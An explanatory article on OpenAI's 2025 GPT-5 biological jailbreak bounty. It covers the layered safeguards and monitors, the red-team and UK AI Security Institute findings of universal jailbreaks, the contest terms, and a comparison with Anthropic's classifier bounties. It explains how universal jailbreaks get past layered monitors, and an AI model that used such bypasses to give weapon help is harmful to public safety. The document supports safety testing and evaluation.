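# OpenAI's GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty of 2025

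## Which safeguards was the bounty meant to test, and why look for a universal jailbreak?

In the GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered money to outside researchers who could get past the protections meant to stop GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Applications opened on August 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), the task was to find a single prompt that would get ten forbidden questions answered, and the first person to do so would earn $25,000.

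A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report flaws. Software companies have long used them to find security holes. OpenAI was looking for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its developer trained or configured it to withhold, and a universal jailbreak is a single prompt or strategy that works across many forbidden questions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The effort required varies, however. The institute compared two unnamed systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed more than 7 hours and a new method to break the second.

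OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published on July 17, 2025, gives the fullest public description of the safeguards (everything OpenAI has put in place to stop misuse). A system card is a developer's report on how it tested and protected a model. ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code, released about a month before GPT-5. OpenAI later described testing the biological safeguards of both products in one continuous effort, so it is reasonable to infer that GPT-5's safeguards had a similar design. However, the card's percentages apply only to ChatGPT agent.

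### The threat OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI ranks dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model needs extra protection. A model has High capability if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI promised not to release a High model until the company was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risk.

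ChatGPT agent was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, according to the company's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The rating was a precaution. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, Fortune (2025) reported. In its assessment *Risky Business*, the nonprofit NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without such evidence.

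OpenAI then consulted outside biosecurity experts to work out how an attacker might use the model. It settled on two pathways, one in which novices try to acquire or make a known biological threat and deploy it, and another in which experts seek help to create or modify one. The team mapped the stages of such a project and identified the critical steps, where failure would seriously delay or stop the attempt and where AI would help most. OpenAI concluded from this that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months.

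Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts partly supported this view after each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that does not refuse requests. They thought an inexperienced user would still need laboratory skill and judgement, and that the model's errors of detail could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Their main concern was a resourceful novice who persists.

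### The safeguards, step by step

The first safeguard is training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and to withhold detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, which are areas of biology useful for both medicine and weapons. The model can still give general scientific explanations.

OpenAI does not rely on training alone, so it also uses two automated monitors. The topical classifier is a fast model that decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, the content goes to the reasoning monitor, a slower model that determines which category of biological risk an answer falls into and therefore whether the user may see it. Together they cover all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI tuned both monitors to miss little, which leads to false alarms. On a deliberately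 hard test set, about a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged was acceptable.

OpenAI backs up the monitors with account bans. Automated systems and human reviewers scan conversations for attempts to build a biological threat. OpenAI can ban users who make such attempts, look for their other accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

The last safeguard is what OpenAI calls rapid remediation. A team collects reports of jailbreaks from social media, the agent's traffic and a bug bounty. It checks that a reported jailbreak works and that the monitors missed it, then patches the automated systems and considers whether the model needs retraining. A bounty therefore tests the safeguards and also supplies some of the reports used to improve them.

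### A worked example

The card's figures allow a rough estimate of how the first three layers combine. On hard prompts from red teamers (people authorized to attack a system as an adversary would), training alone produced a safe response 87.9% of the time. The topical classifier caught 96.0% of what it should have caught, a measure called recall, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8%.

Take 1,000 such prompts. Training deals with 879 and leaves 121 unsafe answers. The classifier sends about 116 of these on to the reasoning monitor, which blocks about 97. Some 24 get through:

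0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4%.

OpenAI publishes no such combined figure, and this one is only an illustration, because each number comes from a different test set. OpenAI measured the classifier on text representative of everyday traffic, not text written to defeat it, so 0.960 may overstate how well it works under attack. The reasoning monitor's test set included borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so 0.838 may understate how well it works. The result also depends on the prompts used to test the training. On a second set, which resembled risky production traffic, training produced safe responses 96.9% of the time, and the same calculation gives 0.6%.

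The more serious problem is that multiplying the rates assumes the layers fail independently, so that a prompt that gets past the training is no more likely than any other to get past the monitors. Someone building a universal jailbreak tries to break this assumption by adjusting one prompt until it gets past every layer, then reusing it. The leak rate for that prompt could be close to 100%, whatever the average is for other prompts.

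### Why a reusable bypass matters more than a lapse

If the 2.4% success rate did hold, an attacker who kept trying would need about 42 attempts on average to get one unsafe answer, and more than 400 to get ten. For every unsafe answer that got through, the monitors would have blocked about four, and each block is a reason to review the account. A project that needs months of answers would therefore be slow and easy to notice, and a universal jailbreak removes both obstacles.

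Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, put this reasoning into a formula. The group included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, and the developer in their example is hypothetical. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests that a project needs, *Q* the rate at which a novice would make them of an unprotected model, and *E(r)* the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for all *r* requests. Work that would take *r/Q* with the unprotected model then takes

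*r/Q + E(r)*

for the same chance of success. If every question needs its own jailbreak, *E(r)* climbs with each request. With a universal jailbreak the attacker pays once, and the curve goes nearly flat. If somebody posts the jailbreak online, later users pay almost nothing.

The length of the project also gives the developer time to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards after a universal jailbreak appeared. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within one month would be in time. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the three months is not an estimate for any real product.

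The argument relies heavily on the assumption that causing harm takes many requests. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make where a few answers are enough, or where an attacker can act within days. OpenAI's reasoning has the same weakness. If one leaked answer about a critical step were decisive, a single lapse would matter a great deal, and universal jailbreaks would be the wrong thing to look for. The experts' comments about laboratory skill suggest that this is less likely for novices, but they are less reassuring about the second pathway, in which the user is already an expert.

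### What testers found before the bounty

Sixteen red teamers from OpenAI's network, each with a biosafety-relevant PhD and experience of earlier campaigns, tested a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent with early forms of the monitors. They tried to score as highly as possible on a rubric that reflected the threat model. They believed they had obtained something unsafe in 110 of their 179 submissions. They considered the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Sixteen of the 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI reports that before release it either patched each of these or decided on review that the content was allowed. These 16 submissions can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the testers chose what to submit and their total number of attempts isn't in the system card.

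In a separate exercise, novices, mostly contractors trained in sciences other than biology, took two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous agents, one with ordinary web search and one with ChatGPT agent available. The average score on the first topic was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it; on the second it was 37.8% and 36.9%. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and found none. The result is somewhat reassuring about novices who have an hour and the product as it stands, but it has little bearing on a novice who has got a working universal jailbreak from someone else.

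FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the agent. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each able to bypass some layers of safeguards but not all, and warned that relying heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use could create a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had similarly tested.

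The same group got further with GPT-5. FAR.AI (2025), in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, described the new safeguards as stronger than those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but reported that its testers had fully bypassed all the real-time ones. OpenAI mitigated that vulnerability before release. The bypass is probably the most informative result from before the bounty, because it concerns the model the bounty covered.

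The UK AI Security Institute did the most in-depth testing. It started with o3 and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of attack and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. The testers had information that no criminal would have, including the policy text and the chain of thought that the reasoning monitor writes before giving a verdict.

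That collaboration ran from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports across the two products. Some described configurations that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation, the automated checks that flag or block prompts and answers. OpenAI says the institute thought the safeguards had been "substantially strengthened". Towards the end of the collaboration, developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags.

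OpenAI concludes from those flags that its monitoring would probably catch a malicious user developing such an attack, and that a ban would eventually follow. This is a prediction, because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute's testers. The closest direct test was a two-day trial with ChatGPT agent, in which every active red teamer entered the high-risk review queue and staff banned them all. That result is encouraging, but red teamers have little reason to hide what they are doing.

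The UK AI Security Institute confirmed the privileged access in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that biosecurity testing with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreak paths. He did not say how many came from the testing with each company.

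### Where the bounty fits in OpenAI's argument

In the card, OpenAI accepts that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks in ChatGPT agent after release, but it considers the risk sufficiently small for three main reasons. Finding one will be challenging, users who seek dangerous content may lose their accounts, and the company expects to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks, and respond to them, through its bug bounty and rapid remediation.

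The evidence for these reasons was uneven in July 2025. The red-team results supported the first, and the two-day trial supported the second. The third was mostly a plan, since OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the invitation to the earlier contest for ChatGPT agent, has the same date as the card.

Even the first reason was weaker than the amount of testing suggests. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the card, observed that OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities the red teamers found, which left it unclear how hard the next one would be to find. Patching makes a system safer but also puts the earlier measurements out of date, and the only way to update them is to attack the patched system again. OpenAI intended its bounty to do this by testing whether a reproducible universal jailbreak still existed after deployment, so that it could repair the safeguards quickly if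 one did.

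## What did the bounty ask for, who could enter and what did it pay?

To win the main prize, an entrant had to find one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten challenge questions, a fixed set about biology and chemistry that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI required the answers to come "from a clean chat without prompting moderation", meaning in a new conversation and without triggering the automated checks around the model. A winning prompt therefore could not depend on earlier messages, so someone else could copy it and expect much the same result.

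The moderation condition was probably the hardest to meet. The GPT-5 system card describes an exercise on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Red teamers made 28,367 attempts on gpt-5-thinking, GPT-5's main reasoning model, and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of about 1%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten from each. The monitor that checks the model's answers would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were grading errors, so none would have qualified for the bounty's main prize.

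A second exercise had a similar result. Nineteen red teamers with biology PhDs spent about 380 hours testing gpt-5-thinking through the API, the interface for software developers, and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for making a weapon, and that the monitor would have blocked all three. However, the UK AI Security Institute showed that the condition could be met by finding one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the card.

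### What changed from the ChatGPT agent bounty

OpenAI had run almost the same contest for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It offered the same prizes and also asked for one prompt that would get ten questions answered from a clean chat, but it did not mention moderation.

The added condition matters only when a monitor lets an answer through but flags the conversation or account for review. On a literal reading of the rules, such an answer could have counted in July but not in September. If a monitor blocks an answer, the entry fails under either set of rules because the question remains unanswered.

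OpenAI has not explained the change. It fits the company's reliance on flags and bans to catch attackers, but OpenAI may also have only written down what it had meant all along. The company kept the condition in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

It is less clear whether the condition applied only to the finished prompt or also to its development. Even the UK institute's jailbreak would have raised many flags while its testers were developing it. The words "from a clean chat" suggest that only the final run mattered. If development counted too, the contest would have been nearly impossible to win, since the safeguards blocked Gray Swan's red teamers about once every four messages. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it exempted entrants from account bans, as it had exempted the institute's testers.

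### Which GPT-5, and what counts as an answer?

OpenAI limited the bounty to "GPT‑5 only", but GPT-5 is a family of models. The two monitors cover gpt-5-thinking, its pro version and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI does not list other GPT-5 models, such as gpt-5-main-mini, among those with this protection. The bounty presumably targeted the protected models, since OpenAI wanted to test their safeguards, but the company did not say this explicitly.

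The GPT-5 card also states that GPT-5's monitors are the same models that protect ChatGPT agent, which readers could only infer from the earlier card. OpenAI reused the earlier test results and did not test the monitors again. The figures for training are new. On the hard prompts from red teamers, gpt-5-thinking gave a safe response 92.1% of the time, which lowers the result of the rough calculation above from 2.4% to 1.5%.

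OpenAI did not define what it means to "successfully answer" a question, which could have mattered in a close case. According to the system card, FAR.AI spent 80 hours testing before release and found a potential attack that bypassed the monitoring but made the answers substantially worse. FAR.AI's own report describes a full bypass, which sounds more serious, but the two accounts may describe different stages of the work. Someone who obtained ten vague or garbled answers through such an attack would have had no published standard for judging whether they had won.

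The word "prompt" is similarly unclear. In the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI described the July bounty as a "ladder" of steps that researchers try to solve with a single jailbreak strategy. A strategy could allow some rewording from one question to the next, while a prompt sounds like fixed text. The GPT-5 announcement refers to a "ten-level" challenge, which may mean that the questions get harder, though OpenAI doesn't confirm this. It also doesn't say whether each question gets its own clean chat or all ten go into one.

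### Who could enter

OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of trusted biology red teamers and considered applications from researchers with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. They and their collaborators needed existing ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI gave accepted participants access to a dedicated bounty platform.

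Every participant had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications. Read literally, the NDA would stop a winner from publishing the prompt or announcing the win without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI has not said publicly how long the NDA lasts or whether it has exceptions.

These terms are narrower than those of an ordinary bug bounty, which usually lets any outsider submit a report. OpenAI called the ChatGPT agent bounty "public" in July 2025, but when it announced a separate safety bounty in March 2026, it described the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 contests as "private bug bounty campaigns" (OpenAI, 2026). "Private" is more accurate, because only the invitation was public.

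### When it ran

Applications opened at 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on August 25, 2025, and closed at 11:59 p.m. on September 15, according to OpenAI's application portal, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025). OpenAI scheduled testing to begin on September 16.

Two early press reports gave dates exactly a week earlier than OpenAI's. LatestLY's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Programme* (2025), a news item built around a social media post of August 25, gave the application deadline as September 8. Geekflare's *OpenAI Will Pay $25,000 to Jailbreak GPT-5* (2025) gave the start of testing as September 9. As in OpenAI's schedule, testing would start the day after applications closed. It seems likely that OpenAI extended the schedule by a week and that the two outlets had correctly reported the original one.

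The announcement now on OpenAI's website is dated September 5, three days before the earlier deadline, so the company may have changed the deadline then. Neither the announcement nor the portal mentions an earlier deadline or explains the change, so there is no way to tell why OpenAI made it.

The extension gave applicants three weeks, compared with 12 days for the ChatGPT agent bounty, where the deadline and the start of testing were both on July 29. Because OpenAI accepted people on a rolling basis in both contests, it could vet early applicants well before testing began. It gave no end date for testing in either contest, so the published rules don't show how long the $25,000 remained on offer.

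### What different entries would have earned

OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak to clear all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to answer all ten with multiple prompts. It could also make smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion. The entries below are invented to show how the rules would apply.

| Invented entry | Prize | What OpenAI left unspecified |
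|---|---|---|
| One prompt clears all ten questions, unflagged, before anyone else does | $25,000 | How many times the prompt must work |
| One prompt clears nine questions | No fixed prize; a smaller award is possible | The size of the award, and how many questions earn one |
| One prompt clears all ten, but a monitor flags one of the answers | Not the $25,000; a smaller award is possible | Whether a flag counts if the answer still reaches the user |
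| Ten prompts clear one question each | $10,000, if no team has done it before | Whether the moderation condition applies, and whether one person counts as a team |
| A second finder clears all ten with a different prompt | No fixed prize; a smaller award is possible | Whether a new method earns anything, and whether finding or reporting it first counts |

Someone who finds a prompt that clears nine questions could still look for a second prompt that clears the remaining one and submit both. Two prompts count as "multiple", so the pair would appear to qualify for the $10,000.

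A team that needed ten separate prompts would win the same prize, although a prompt that works on nine of the ten questions is much closer to the reusable bypass in Clymer and colleagues' argument. OpenAI could recognize the difference with a discretionary award, but an entrant could not count on that.

Flagging is the hardest condition for an entrant to judge. Entrants can see when ChatGPT withholds an answer, but they may not be able to see that a system has marked the conversation for later review. OpenAI would probably have had to check its own records before confirming a win.

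### How strict is the all-ten condition?

Suppose that a prompt gets any one question answered, without a flag, with probability *p*, and that success on one question has no effect on the others. The chance of clearing all ten in a single run is then *p*¹⁰. For a prompt that works 90% of the time,

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349,

or about 35%. The prompt is slightly more likely to clear exactly nine questions, which has a probability of 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.387, or 39%. If *p* falls to 0.8, the chance of clearing all ten drops to 11%, and at 0.5 it is about one in a thousand.

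How much this matters depends on whether OpenAI would accept one successful run. With five attempts, a prompt that succeeds on each question 90% of the time has an 88% chance of clearing all ten at least once. Its chance of clearing all ten in two consecutive runs is 12%. OpenAI described the aim of the July bounty as finding a "reproducible" jailbreak, but it did not set a reproducibility threshold for either contest. Its 2026 safety bounty requires prompt injections, in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's AI agent, to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Under the same standard, a prompt would need to succeed on each challenge question about 93% of the time, since 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5.

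The assumption of independence is unlikely to hold exactly. If the questions are so alike that a prompt either works on all of them or fails on all of them, a prompt with an average success rate of 90% will work on the whole set 90% of the time. If one question is much better protected than the rest, a prompt with the same average might work on the other nine every time but never on the tenth, and so have no chance of winning the $25,000.

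## What has been disclosed since, and how did OpenAI change the bounty?

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a winner, a payout, the number of entrants or any finding from the GPT-5 bounty. OpenAI's announcement page still showed only the invitation in June 2026, nine months after testing began. Web and news searches as of early December 2026, including one for a winner or payout, found only announcements and reports of the terms.

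OpenAI might also have reported a result in its system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does not mention a bounty. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI explains the purpose of its biological bounty in one short passage that gives no results from 2025. The sections on outside red teaming in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describe several other tests but not the bounty. A result could still be in another OpenAI system card, or in a participant's post that the searches missed.

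### Why the silence is hard to read

Because of the NDA, news of a win would probably have to come from OpenAI. Its silence is evidence that nobody won, but only if OpenAI would be more likely to announce a win than to announce that there was no winner.

Suppose that someone thought in advance that there was a 30% chance of a win. If OpenAI would stay silent half the time after a win and always after a contest without one, the silence should lower that estimate to

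0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

But a company might prefer to publicize that its safeguards had held. If OpenAI would never announce a win, and would announce the result 30% of the time when nobody won, the same silence should raise the estimated chance of a win to 38%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the company knows which case is closer to the truth.

OpenAI has published unflattering results from other tests. It reported that the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and that the jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. A configuration problem then prevented the institute from checking the final fixes. OpenAI also reported that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to the launch. These reports are some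 evidence that OpenAI doesn't hide all bad news. However, the institute is a government body that publishes its own findings, while the bounty's participants are bound by an NDA.

OpenAI has published less on biology. Before GPT-5.5 launched, persistent expert red teamers could make the model itself fail, but OpenAI says the reasoning monitor identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. The final configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak that OpenAI had verified. The company doesn't say how many people took part or how many attempts they made. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic biological risks, also assessed GPT-5.5 but did not systematically test it against jailbreaks. It remained uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

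SecureBio has since shown that results from an outside test of biological safeguards can be published quickly. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of a newer OpenAI model that rarely refused one set of dangerous requests when its automated monitors were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13 and published a summary on December 2. The summary describes the weakness and the fix without revealing how to attack the model, and OpenAI could presumably do the same for a bounty result.

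### OpenAI's second thoughts about GPT-5

In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology as a precaution. In March 2026, it wrote in an appendix to the GPT-5.4 system card that it now believes GPT-5 did not reach that level.

The main evidence is a randomized trial in which novices attempted virology tasks in a real laboratory. The control group could use the internet, and the other group could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 became available partway through. The main outcome represented a complete laboratory workflow, and 5.2% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the control group. A pooled estimate suggested that AI made novices about 1.42 times as successful on average, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

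The trial is relevant to the bounty because the researchers had access to the models without safety classifiers, which put participants in roughly the position of a novice who was given a working universal jailbreak. The result suggests that a winning prompt for GPT-5 would have helped such a person less than OpenAI feared when it designed the safeguards.

That conclusion is less secure than OpenAI's phrase "compelling evidence" implies. The interval ranges from a reduction in success to more than a doubling. OpenAI acknowledges that participants may have had weaker incentives than a real attacker and that some did not make full use of the models, though it thinks these limitations don't change the conclusion. The trial also did not cover expert users.

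Despite GPT-5's lower rating, a successful jailbreak of it could still have mattered for later models if the jailbreak or the method behind it also worked on them. OpenAI continues to treat its more capable releases as High, and it applied the safeguards described in the GPT-5 card to GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Jailbreaks and the public Safety Bug Bounty

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for ways to abuse its products that are not ordinary security flaws. It put jailbreaks out of scope and referred researchers to the private campaigns it runs "periodically", such as those on biological risk in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It did not say how either campaign had ended.

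This left no advertised prize for someone who found a biological jailbreak between campaigns. OpenAI said it might consider other flaws case by case if they led directly to user harm and had a specific remedy. A researcher could not be sure that a universal jailbreak would qualify, especially since the same announcement explicitly excluded jailbreaks.

The public bounty covers ways to evade account suspensions and bans, which are one part of the biological safeguards. Only the private campaigns continued to cover attacks on the model's training and the monitors.

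### The GPT-5.5 bounty and the continuing programme

About four weeks later, on April 23, 2026, OpenAI invited applications for its next bounty, which covered GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of its coding agent. Testing ran from April 28 to July 27, according to the news site NeuronFeed (2026), and OpenAI later confirmed the end date.

On July 9, before that contest had finished, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become an ongoing private programme. Anyone who had applied for the GPT-5.5 bounty would not need to reapply. All three versions require an NDA.

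| | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Continuing programme, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Ten biology and chemistry questions | Five biology questions | A "predefined biosafety challenge"; number of questions not stated |
| In scope | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop only | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 |
| Prize for a universal jailbreak | $25,000 | $25,000, raised to $50,000 on July 9 | $50,000 |
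| Prize for using several prompts | $10,000 | None listed | None listed |
| Applications | August 25 to September 15 | April 23 to June 22 | Rolling |
| Testing | From September 16; no end date given | April 28 to July 27 | Ongoing |

Every version of the bounty also allows OpenAI to make smaller awards for partial wins. The July announcement does not repeat the requirements that a jailbreak start from a clean chat and not trigger moderation, but participants may have received fuller rules.

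The model now in scope is not publicly known. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's announcement (2026) still named GPT-5.6. The company had said the programme would cover its frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", and that it would tell participants about changes. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so it may have added that model without updating the public page.

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The safeguards on Sol and Terra include a monitor that Luna lacks. OpenAI does not say publicly whether the bounty covers all three models, and it also left this open for the GPT-5 family.

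No result from the GPT-5.5 bounty or the continuing programme appears to be public either.

### What the changed terms allow one to infer

The reduction from ten questions to five looks like a large concession. On the same assumptions as the calculation for ten questions, a prompt that works 90% of the time would clear all five with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590,

or 59%, compared with 35% for ten. For a prompt that works 80% of the time, the chance rises from 11% to 33%.

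This comparison assumes that the old and new questions are equally hard, which outsiders can't check because OpenAI has kept both sets secret. If a prompt's success rate is *p* on each of the ten old questions and *q* on each of the five new ones, the two contests are equally difficult when *q*⁵ = *p*¹⁰, or *q* = *p*². A prompt that succeeds on 90% of the old questions would therefore gain nothing from the shorter list if its success rate on the new ones were 81%. The model and its safeguards had also changed, so the number of questions alone isn't enough to tell whether the GPT-5.5 bounty was easier to win.

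OpenAI has not explained why it dropped chemistry from the bounty. In the GPT-5.4 card, it says it prioritizes biological evaluations because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones, which could also explain this change. Nor has it explained why it restricted the bounty to Codex Desktop. Because of the restriction, entrants knew exactly which product to attack, but if they failed to break GPT-5.5 there, that would not show that the model was equally well protected in ChatGPT.

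OpenAI dropped the prize for using several prompts, which fits its emphasis on universal jailbreaks. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it worries less about jailbreaks for individual cybersecurity tasks, for much the same reason as Clymer and colleagues, and it may take the same view in biology. But it might also have dropped the prize because someone won it easily in 2025, or because nobody tried for it.

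The reason for the higher reward is just as unclear. OpenAI may have raised it because too few good researchers had applied, because nobody had succeeded, or because somebody had succeeded and the report proved valuable. The company may also have been raising its payments generally. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported a higher maximum for the separate security bounty in November, but that increase is weak evidence about the July decision because it came four months later.

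Another possibility is that GPT-5.6 was harder to jailbreak. If new safeguards halve an entrant's chance of winning, doubling the prize keeps the expected reward the same. The additional monitor on Sol and Terra tracks patterns inside the model as it writes and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and made fixes based on the results.

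However, the training layer did slightly worse. With training alone, Sol gave a safe response 94.3% of the time on OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. Continuing the programme is consistent with that view, whether or not anyone had won before.

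The timing of the increase is slightly better evidence, but only about GPT-5.5. OpenAI doubled the reward with 18 days of testing left. In the April rules, it had promised the money only to the first universal jailbreak, so doubling it would make most sense if nobody had yet claimed it. But in the July announcement, OpenAI offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak" and does not mention being first. It may have begun to pay for more than one, so someone could already have won.

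## How much can a bounty of this design show?

Anthropic has run several bounties much like OpenAI's and published their methods and results, which makes them the best available comparison. Anthropic protects its Claude models with constitutional classifiers, which are monitors trained on examples that a model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first test of these classifiers, in which outsiders attacked a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

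### Anthropic's first bounty for the classifiers

Anthropic recruited entrants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms. Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applications, including academics, experienced red teamers and motivated newcomers. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Sharma and colleagues used activity logs and entrants' self-reported hours to estimate the total effort at about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They warn that the self-reports may inflate the estimate.

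Entrants to Anthropic's bounty had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic told them how the safeguards were built and paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions they got answered. For most of the programme, entrants could also resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

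A language model wrote a grading rubric for each question, listing the key information that a version of Claude without safeguards usually gave. Another model scored each entrant's answer against the rubric. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average of the Claude version without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, though nine passed more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed more than five. Anthropic still paid $95,000, including nearly $3,000 for completed surveys.

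The result is less reassuring than it sounds because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, which would have made it useless as a product. Many of the highest-scoring entries also exploited the grading more than they defeated the safeguards, earning points for answers that were probably much less useful than the unguarded model's. One report seemed to clear all ten questions, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count the error as a failure of the classifiers, although an attacker could have exploited it just as well as one. OpenAI's bounty had an advantage here because its entrants attacked a model already on the market, so the test presumably included errors of this kind.

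### What happened when Anthropic tried again

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight questions, one per level. It offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first person to pass every level with different jailbreaks. OpenAI's prizes have a very similar structure. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants took part in more than 300,000 chats. One team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak, another with a "borderline-universal" one, and two with several jailbreaks each. Anthropic paid the four teams a total of $55,000.

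The challenge had fewer questions, and HackerOne does not say how strictly Anthropic had set the classifiers. Their strictness may have mattered more than who was trying to beat them, so the results do not establish that open contests find what invited ones miss.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported bounties on four later versions of the safeguards, each with eight questions. For the last two versions, Anthropic gave entrants sample questions and the grading rubrics, and found that this improved the quality of submissions. It raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted money towards universal attacks by paying less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and replaced four of the eight questions.

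Anthropic's final version did best. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, entrants found one "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with half the detail the unguarded model gives. Nobody got answers to all eight. The final version achieved this while refusing only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

The version before it is more useful for interpreting OpenAI's bounty. Entrants sent 569,000 queries and found no jailbreak that answered every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

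The counts are also too small to rank the last two versions. Entrants had found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the earlier one. At that rate,

5 × 198,000 / 569,000 ≈ 1.7

would be expected in the final version's 198,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce one or none about 48% of the time. There may be other good reasons to think that the final version is stronger, but the difference between these two rates is weak evidence for it.

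### What a reader needs to know about a bounty

If the grading is sound, a winning entry shows that a universal jailbreak exists. A contest without a winner is much harder to interpret, because its value as evidence depends on how long people tried, how skilled they were and what they had to achieve.

A simple model shows the importance of effort. Suppose that entrants find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is then

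*e*^(−*λT*),

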